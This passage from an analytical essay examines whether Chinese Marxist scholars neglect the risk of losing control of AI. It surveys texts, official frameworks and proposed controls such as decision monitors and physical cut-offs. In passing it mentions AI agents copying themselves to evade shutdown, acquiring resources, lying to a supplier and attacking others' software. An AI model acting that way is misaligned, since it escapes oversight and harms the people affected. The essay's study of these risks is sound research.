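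Jiang checked the model against 78 articles labelled by hand and then adjusted its answers. For each topic in each group of articles, such as Chinese social science from 2020 to 2024, Jiang calculated the share of sampled articles that the model had labelled correctly, and kept the model's yes answers only if that share was at least 0.5. With ten sampled articles, five correct labels would keep every yes in the group, while four would remove them all. A single sampled article could therefore remove a topic from a whole group, which may be why a topic seems to fade.

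Jiang attributes the Chinese emphasis on security to a Confucian concern for social stability. Zhu cites Song Bing, who argues that Confucianism, Buddhism and Daoism have made Chinese people less fearful of AI as a moral agent. These traditions are a weak explanation for Chinese attitudes to AI if they can account for both more worry and less.

The thesis does not support the idea that Chinese academics in general overlook loss of control. If Marxists neglect it, that would set them apart from their colleagues. Jiang treats 2020 to 2024 as a single later period, with no break at ChatGPT's release, so the comparison can't show whether large models changed the discussion.

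### Twelve Marxist texts

Individual texts can show what a yes-or-no count misses, especially the difference between writing about autonomous machines and writing about machines that defy their operators. One recent example is Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun's *社会生产的自动化及其后果* (roughly, "The automation of social production and its consequences", 2026). The table lists it with eleven other texts by authors who use Marx's concepts.

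| Text | Machine autonomy | AI escaping its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Liu Haijun (2021) | Main theme | A danger under capital, for which the cure is public ownership |
| Yuan Wei (2021) | Main theme | Impossible, because AI is not capable of practice |
| Wang Xingfu (2023) | Main theme | The decisive question |
| Huang Zaisheng (2023) | Passing remark | Absent: agents work under human supervision |
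| Xiao Feng (2024) | Main theme | Absent: the model may become a subject, but a helpful one |
| Kong Jiangyan (2024) | Passing remark | Absent |
| Liu Weibing (2024) | Passing remark | A halting mechanism, meant for biased output |
| Wen Xu (2025) | Passing remark | Safeguards against "enslaving" people, without detail |
| Xu Jingyi (2025) | Absent from the argument | Absent |
| Wang Yaqi (2026) | Passing remark | A reason for alignment standards that engineers can verify |
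| Wen Ping (2026) | Main theme | AI may hold power over people; the remedies are tracing and accountability |
| Hu and Wang (2026) | Main theme | Half a sentence and a footnote |

Machine autonomy is a main theme in six of the twelve papers and is mentioned in passing in five. But only Liu Haijun, Wang Xingfu and Wang Yaqi treat an AI system escaping its operators' control as a serious possibility, and only Wang Yaqi treats it as a problem for engineers to solve.

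The twelve texts are an illustration, not a random sample. Yuan, Wang Xingfu and Wen Ping wrote specifically about whether machines might come to dominate people, so a random sample would probably include more texts like Xu's. Whether a text treats loss of control as a main theme or a passing remark is also a matter of judgement, particularly for Xiao, who is more interested in stored labour than in what a model might do.

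Hu and Wang's article is almost entirely about autonomy but hardly touches on loss of control. Hu, a professor at Nanjing University's School of Marxism, and Wang, a doctoral student there, describe three stages of automation. In the first, the factories Marx described, workers became organs of a machine. In the second, the "technological society" that Marcuse and the French thinker Jacques Ellul described in the mid-twentieth century, technology shaped people's wishes as well as their work. In the third, "cybernetic society", networks and AI also automate the production of meaning, for example by generating images and essays.

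Hu and Wang see AI as essentially a tool, but an unusual one, because people want it to combine and command all their other tools. They fear that this will turn society into a monster that is harder and harder to understand and control. They quote Ellul's view that technology now advances with almost no decisive human intervention, but add that this doesn't mean machines breaking away by themselves, as in dystopian films. Their example is consumer electronics, where companies such as Apple and Huawei must keep innovating to survive, customers feel they must keep upgrading, and nobody, including governments and universities, has the final say.

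Hu and Wang raise loss of control in the narrower sense when they call AI a "wilful" tool, citing its hallucinations, and say that it could produce the ghost in the machine that Norbert Wiener feared. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in a 1960 article that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, because they may not be able to intervene in time. His concern is very close to what engineers now call alignment. Hu and Wang cite the article in a footnote, then turn to smartphones, online mobs and the way people perform their lives for an audience. They conclude that the issue is the survival of civilisation, not the ethics of controlling technology, and that it calls for a different mode of production.

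Ownership plays only a small part in Hu and Wang's argument. They even write that technology came to replace capital as the main force shaping industrial society. So if their Marxism leads them to overlook misbehaving machines, it is because they tend to look for power in society as a whole, and at that scale one AI agent lying to a supplier is too small to notice.

### Chinese authors who put loss of control first

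Other Chinese authors do notice the risk of losing control of AI. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (roughly, "From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance"), Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student in politics and law at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, asks how China could prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Weng argues that risk management usually covers how a danger develops and what harm it does. Weng adds a step before these, examining what kind of system causes the danger, and a step after them, examining what burdens it leaves to later generations.

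For Weng, the worst case is that AI breaks out of human control and that values, science and social order then collapse. Designers should treat this as certain, however unlikely it seems, and prepare for it in several ways:

- Monitors would follow a system's underlying decisions as well as its visible output.
- A physical cut-off, independent of the software, would work like a circuit breaker.
- Models that can write code by themselves would undergo a "cognitive audit" every month.
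- If one country detected an extreme risk, it could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide.
- Developers would be liable for life for extreme harm.

Some of this is impractical. Nearly every leading model can now write code, no government can freeze another country's systems, and a switch in one data centre won't stop an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. Treating every catastrophe as certain also gives officials no way to decide which to prepare for first. But Weng does address how to stop a system while it is running, which Wen Ping's remedies leave out.

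Weng also quotes Marx's remark in the 1844 *Manuscripts* that the machine adapts to human weakness in order to turn the weak human being into a machine. Weng takes this as a warning that blind trust in AI would make people its slaves. The quotation comes at the end and supports little of the argument, which draws more on Bostrom and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, but it shows that a Marxist text can also be used to warn about loss of control.

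The Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has also given the subject prominence. In January 2026 it interviewed Zeng Yi (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). Zeng rejects any simple comparison between superintelligence and earlier tools. Zeng sees failed alignment and loss of control as the central risks, because a small error in the goals of a very capable system can lead to catastrophe. Zeng doubts that training on human feedback will work for such a system and would rather go a little more slowly than rush.

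Zeng expects superintelligence to be conscious and close to a form of life, and hopes it will develop empathy of its own. Yuan's objection that AI has no mind applies to these ideas, but not to the argument about small errors. Zeng and Wen Ping both want people to stay in charge, but Zeng thinks comparing AI to tools hides how hard that is.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), the philosophers behind the Fudan proposal for a contract between humans and machines, make the same complaint at greater length. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, the English version of their report, calls the view of AI as an instrument widespread and short-termist. They say this view leads people to overlook how far the risks of advanced AI differ from those of ordinary tools. With superintelligence, they write, the question is whether humanity can "retain overall control and value leadership".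 They use some of Marx's vocabulary, describing superintelligence as a new subject that restructures the productive forces and the relations of production.

Yang and colleagues' own theory moves away from control. In the Chinese version, they discuss a framework by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, that lists loss of control alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risk. They think identifying and measuring risks in this way works for ordinary AI but will fail for superintelligence. They prefer to speak of "spherical" risk, a term based on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that people become who they are inside shared spaces. Their main case is Jonathan Gavalas, an American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself about two months later. His father has sued Google. The case raises grave questions about what a chatbot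 can do to someone, but it is little help in working out how to stop an agent that ignores instructions. The proposed contract is more relevant, because it would suspend an action when it detected a conflict and leave the decision to people.

Official documents also mention loss of control. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry published in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, which also sets the tests for politically sensitive answers, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework. The long-term risks it lists include an AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. The second version, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

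Leading computer scientists had raised the subject earlier, and Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of three of them. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only once machines were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. Logogram finds some of their technical proposals confused and notes that Huang's academy produces little safety research. Most of these statements were made in Chinese for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not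 meant mainly to reassure foreigners.

### Four explanations

If a larger sample confirmed that Marxists write less about loss of control than their colleagues, their concepts would be an obvious possible explanation. Someone who traces every harm to an owner has little reason to ask what a machine might do against its owner's wishes. Cugurullo offers some support for this explanation, because he works in Dublin, outside the Chinese system, and still argues that talk of losing control misses the point. But Wang Xingfu and Wang Yaqi use much the same concepts and reach the opposite conclusion, so the concepts may make the subject easy to skip without forcing anyone to skip it.

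Academic specialisation explains more of the pattern. A political economist who studies wages would probably say little about runaway agents whatever theory they used, just as a safety engineer says little about surplus value. The Chinese authors who discuss stopping or aligning machines in most detail are computer scientists, philosophers of technology and a student of national security law. The Marxist who made obedience the central question, Wang Xingfu, is also a philosopher. Zhu's seven articles with a scientist among their authors suggest that few social scientists had a colleague who could explain how a model might act in unintended ways.

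Funding and official priorities could encourage or discourage attention to loss of control. Weng's article came out of a major National Social Science Fund project on the rule of law in national security, and such a grant encourages people to think about disasters. Specialists in ideological education have different duties, so they are more likely to study what a chatbot teaches students. But fear of offending the authorities is a poor explanation for silence about loss of control. According to Logogram, Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable freedom where the leadership has no settled view, and official documents already express concern about loss of control. The best-known incidents also involve American models, and Zhu found that Chinese scholars were quite willing to criticise American companies.

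Some of the silence may reflect when people were writing. Liu Haijun had factory robots in mind in 2021, and Xiao had chatbots in mind in 2024. Neither had seen an agent work for ten days or attack a stranger's software project. But timing doesn't explain all of it. Agency already ranked third in Zhu's sample, most of which dates from 2020, and Wang Xingfu asked about obedience when ChatGPT was six months old. Hu and Wang published in April 2026 and still confined the subject to a footnote.

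Specialisation therefore seems the most likely of the four explanations, and Marxist concepts seem to make it easier for scholars to stay within their specialism. This judgement rests on a few dozen texts and two general counts, and a proper study could overturn it.

### What a study would need

Such a study would start with a list of all Chinese journal articles from, say, 2016 to 2026 that apply Marx's concepts to AI, whether or not they mention ethics. Researchers would draw a random sample and compare it with three other groups: Chinese articles on AI by non-Marxists in the same disciplines, Chinese articles by computer scientists, and Marxist articles from other countries. If Marxists everywhere neglected loss of control while their non-Marxist colleagues discussed it, the likely cause would be Marxist concepts. If Chinese philosophers and economists neglected it whether or not they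 were Marxists, specialisation would be a better explanation. If only Chinese Marxists neglected it, that would suggest institutions and funding as causes.

Researchers would need about 200 articles in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 10 per cent of articles in one and 20 per cent in the other. They would have to read the articles in full, because Jiang's method can't distinguish a warning from a denial. At least two people should classify each article independently and report how often they agree. They would record whether the author thinks AI could act against its operators, how much space the article gives the subject, and whether the proposed remedy is a new owner, a new law or a way to stop the machine. They would need separate categories for "society is out of control" and "the agent is out of control", because otherwise they would wrongly count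 Hu and Wang as writing about AI safety.

The explanations are hard to separate mainly because they apply to the same people. Someone who writes about surplus value and AI usually holds a post in a school of Marxism, may have a state grant and reads little computer science. Exceptions would therefore be especially informative. Liu Fangxi uses Marx's concepts but works at an institute of literature. Cheng Haidong and Chen Fan, at a school of Marxism, based their account of moral machines on interaction rather than ownership. Comparing the same author's work with and without a grant would help to isolate the effect of funding.

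Submission dates could also help explain why articles mention loss of control. If official priorities matter, articles submitted after September 2024 should mention it more often, with the largest increase among authors who hold state grants. If authors respond to the technology, the increase should follow new agents and incidents, such as the British test of July 2026, and should appear in unfunded work too. Publication dates would not be enough, because a journal may take a year to publish an article.

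Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the theory draws attention away from loss of control, since an economist who dropped Marx might write about trade rather than loss of control. To test the effect on readers, researchers could randomly assign students to read either an argument that AI's harms come from its owners or an equally long text about the history of computing. Both groups would then divide an imaginary budget among retraining workers, breaking up monopolies and learning how to stop an AI system that ignores orders.
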